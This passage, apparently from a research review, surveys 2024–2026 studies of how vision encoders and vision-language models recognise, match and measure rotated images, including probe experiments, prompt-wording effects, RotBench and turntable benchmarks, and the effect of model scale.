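The test is somewhat unfair to networks, because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that EfficientNet had labelled wrongly, and its wrong label was the second option. On the other poses, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%. Despite the unfair test, both Gemini models came close to human accuracy in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may reconsider a picture in light of the two options, or that Gemini's training data may have differed, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

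*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, April 2026) tested six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on choosing the main object in a rotated picture from seven options, with the upright original shown next to it. All six were 100% accurate on photographs and at least 94.5% accurate on sketches. These scores don't show that the models can recognize rotated objects, because they could have named each object from the upright original alone.

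### Similarity inside the encoders

Qiu and colleagues also compared the representations of written characters with those of rotated copies. They used printed and handwritten English letters and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, most of them unfamiliar to English readers. The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) and the encoder inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In all four, the cosine similarity between the representations of the original and the copy was high for rotations of up to about 30 degrees and then fell. The drop was steepest in DINOv2, while similarity stayed relatively high at large angles in SigLIP and the Qwen encoder.

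They conclude that the Qwen encoder seems to retain invariance that the full model fails to use. But they do not compare these values with the similarity between different characters, as the invariance score does, so high values alone are not evidence of invariance. DINOv2's steeper fall could likewise mean that it spreads all characters further apart.

In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Qiu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify which of nine angles an image had been rotated by, given the representations of the original and the rotated copy. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe reached 93.3% accuracy with DINOv2, 83.3% with the Qwen encoder, 83.1% with CLIP and 78.3% with SigLIP. The angle was therefore easiest to recover from DINOv2, whose representations changed most with rotation. Accuracy for 90-degree turns was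 almost perfect with every encoder, possibly because a quarter turn only rearranges pixels, whereas other angles blur the strokes slightly.

*Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which shifting an image by one pixel changed which other image had the most similar representation in two large encoders, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). The examples don't show how often this happens.

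### Matching a picture with its rotated copy

For the matching task, Qiu and colleagues showed each model two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. In half the pairs, the second picture was a rotated version of a different image. They rotated photographs and sketches by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and characters by 10 to 90 degrees. The table gives recall, the share of matching pairs that a model accepted.

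| Tested in 2026 | Photographs | Sketches | Printed English letters | Omniglot characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 53.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 31.6% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Nine people who each judged 60 pairs of characters made no errors and took less than three seconds per pair on average.

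Qiu and colleagues argue that the models judge pairs by recognising what the pictures show instead of comparing shapes. This would explain why photographs were easier than sketches. Two photographs that share a dog, a sofa and a window are almost certainly the same photograph, and a model can identify the match without working out the rotation. The different angles do not explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 still accepted more of the true pairs of photographs (97.9%) than of sketches (91.6%) when photographs and sketches were also turned by 10 to 90 degrees.

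The results for characters support the argument less clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on familiar English print than on Omniglot, which fits the argument, but GPT-5.2 had lower recall on English print. It also accepted more false pairs on Omniglot, about 19% compared with 5% on English print. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same on the two sets, 75.6% on Omniglot and 74.3% on English print.

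Changes of size reduced accuracy less. When the second picture showed a character at 10% to 90% of its original size, all six models were at least 98.8% accurate on printed English letters and between 74.2% and 82.6% accurate on Omniglot.

### Wording and the habit of answering "no"

Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only 7% of pairs in which the two photographs were identical. A model that answers "no" to almost everything has low recall regardless of what it perceives, so Qwen's failure to match rotated photographs is hardly evidence about how it responds to rotation.

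Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of wording by replacing the yes-or-no question with a choice between two statements: that the images show the same character, one of them rotated, or that they show different characters. With the new wording, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's recall on printed English letters rose from 6.0% to 81.0%, and the model still rejected every false pair, so most of its apparent failure on these letters came from the original question. On Omniglot, recall rose from 13.5% to 88.8%, but the share of false pairs the model rejected fell from 94.9% to 39.1%, so the new wording mostly replaced missed matches with false matches.

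Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores hardly depended on the wording of the question, but it may still have a response bias, contrary to what Qiu and colleagues infer. On Omniglot, it accepted only 50% to 55% of true pairs and rejected about 99% of false ones under every wording, so it may lean towards answering "different".

Showing GPT-5.2 two worked examples, one true pair and one false, raised its recall on Malayalam characters from 34% to 85%, while its rate of rejecting false pairs fell only from 94% to 91%. On Braille, its recall rose from 8% to 73%. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro on either script.

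Training on ordinary descriptions had a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sketches with captions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog", without any rotated examples. The model's recall on rotated sketches rose from 12.7% to 81.5%, and it still rejected all false pairs. They think the captions helped the language part use information the encoder already provided. The training could also have just weakened the model's tendency to answer "no", which would be enough to produce this result if the model already separated true and false pairs clearly.

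### Saying how far something has turned

Models make a different pattern of errors when asked how far a picture has been rotated. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs counter-clockwise and asked models to choose among four orientations. The table gives accuracy on 50 photographs.

| Tested in 2025 | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
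| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The models usually detected that a picture was on its side but could not reliably identify which way it had been turned. In a simpler test with only quarter turns, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for about 85% of the pictures, regardless of the actual direction. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but its accuracy at 90 degrees improved only when its accuracy at 270 degrees got worse, and vice versa.

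Niu and colleagues found a workaround for GPT-4o's difficulty in identifying how far a picture has been rotated. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model for the angle of each version, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, orientations that GPT-4o usually recognises. Its accuracy on pictures originally rotated by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. The method needs four runs of the model per picture and a short list of possible angles.

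*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve vision-language models on photographs of 73 products on a turntable, which rotated them about a vertical axis and brought different sides into view. The models averaged 87.8% at detecting whether an object had turned. This question was easy because the pairs without rotation used the same photograph twice, so any visible difference meant that the object had turned.

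When the models had to sort the rotations into three ranges (under 60 degrees, 60 to 120, and over 120), their average accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, reached 53.1%, and people reached 88.9%. With nine exact angles to choose from, GPT-5.4 was 34.6% accurate and even people were only 56.5% accurate. When people were wrong, they usually picked a neighbouring angle, such as 45 degrees for 30. Three open models gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of their answers, even when they received no pictures. GPT-5.4 chose these three angles 68.9% of the time, about twice as often as it should have.

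Wang and colleagues then trained linear probes to sort the turns into the same three ranges. They tested one set of probes on the vision encoder and another on the language model's activations just before it answers. The table converts their chance-adjusted scores back to accuracy.

| Tested in 2026 | Model's own answer | Probe on the vision encoder's eighth layer | Probe before the answer, trained on other photographs |
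|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 57.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 52.3% | 44.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32.1% | 59.3% | 47.3% |

The encoder probes had an advantage because they trained on labelled pairs from the same benchmark, though of different objects. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, the lead over the model's own answer shrinks to 2 to 15 percentage points. The models seem to leave some information about the angle unused, but even the best probe was far less accurate than humans, so a lot of the information is either missing or hard to extract with a linear probe.

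Wang and colleagues trained a small decoder, again on other pictures, to estimate the range from the encoder's activations. Adding this estimate to the question as text raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 40.7% to 66.7%, above GPT-5.4's.

Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still for small models. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine open models by showing them short strings of characters and asking what each string would read after a half turn. Seven of the models could read at least 89% of the strings in either orientation, but no model predicted more than 6.1% correctly. Models given the strings as plain text also did much worse at predicting than at reading, so vision is only part of the difficulty.

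### Pose information in the middle layers

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) looked for information about pose in each layer of several vision transformers. They used a task from a classic psychology experiment, in which people decide whether two pictures show the same block figure from different angles or a figure and its mirror image. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to make this decision from its representations of the two pictures. The title therefore refers to what a trained classifier can extract from the encoders, which did not solve the problems unaided.

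CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did better than a transformer trained on class labels. Accuracy was usually highest in the middle layers and fell towards the end, though it fell less in DINOv3. With block figures that could turn freely in three dimensions, only the largest of the three DINOv3 models did better than guessing, and only around its 18th layer. A masked autoencoder failed at every layer.

A representation that ignored rotation completely but changed under mirroring would solve this task perfectly, so success does not prove that a representation contains the pose. Mason and colleagues found more direct evidence by rotating a block figure through a full circle in small steps. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but not in layer 3, the representations formed a smooth ring ordered by angle, which is what equivariance would produce.

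DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep information about mirroring even though the augmented views they trained on included mirrored images. This is possible because the loss directly constrains only the final outputs, as in the methods that Yerxa and colleagues discuss.

### What scale has changed

Larger models and datasets have helped networks name objects, though it is hard to say which mattered more. Abbas and Deny compared two EfficientNets trained on the same 300 million images. The larger one, with 480 million weights, was the best of the 38 networks tested, while the smaller one, with 66 million, did no better than many networks trained on much less data. A large dataset seems to help only if the network has enough capacity. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion images but did not beat the larger EfficientNet. Its augmentation consisted only of crops and flips, whereas EfficientNet's included rotations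 and shears.

Increasing model size improved the matching of rotated characters less than rewording the prompt did. Qwen2.5-VL's recall on Omniglot was 2% with 7 billion weights, 14% with 32 billion and 18% with 72 billion. On printed English letters, the 72-billion version did worse than the 32-billion one. GPT and Gemini scored higher, but their developers do not publish series of models that differ only in size or data, so it is unclear whether size or data explains the higher scores.

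Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, argue that more data cannot fully solve the problem. The order of three-dimensional rotations matters. For example, tipping a book forwards and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position than turning it first and then tipping it. If a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is true, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot work out the combined effect of arbitrarily long sequences of such rotations. They conclude that a vision transformer cannot represent these rotations faithfully. In their experiments, its representations of three-dimensional rotations became less accurate as the sequences grew longer.

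The conclusion seems too strong for ordinary pictures. An encoder receives only the final image, in which the rotations have already been combined. The proof relies on the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, and a sequence of these of any length ends in one of 60 poses. The encoder has to distinguish those poses but not retrace the sequence. The theorem is more relevant to a model that must work out the result of a series of rotations from a written description.

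Models have improved only modestly at measuring rotation. In the October 2026 turntable test, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, sorted 42.0% of turns into the correct range, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Newer models may do better. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models of 2025 had failed, though it calls the overall progress limited. Those problems did not specifically test rotation, and none of the rotation experiments above included either model.
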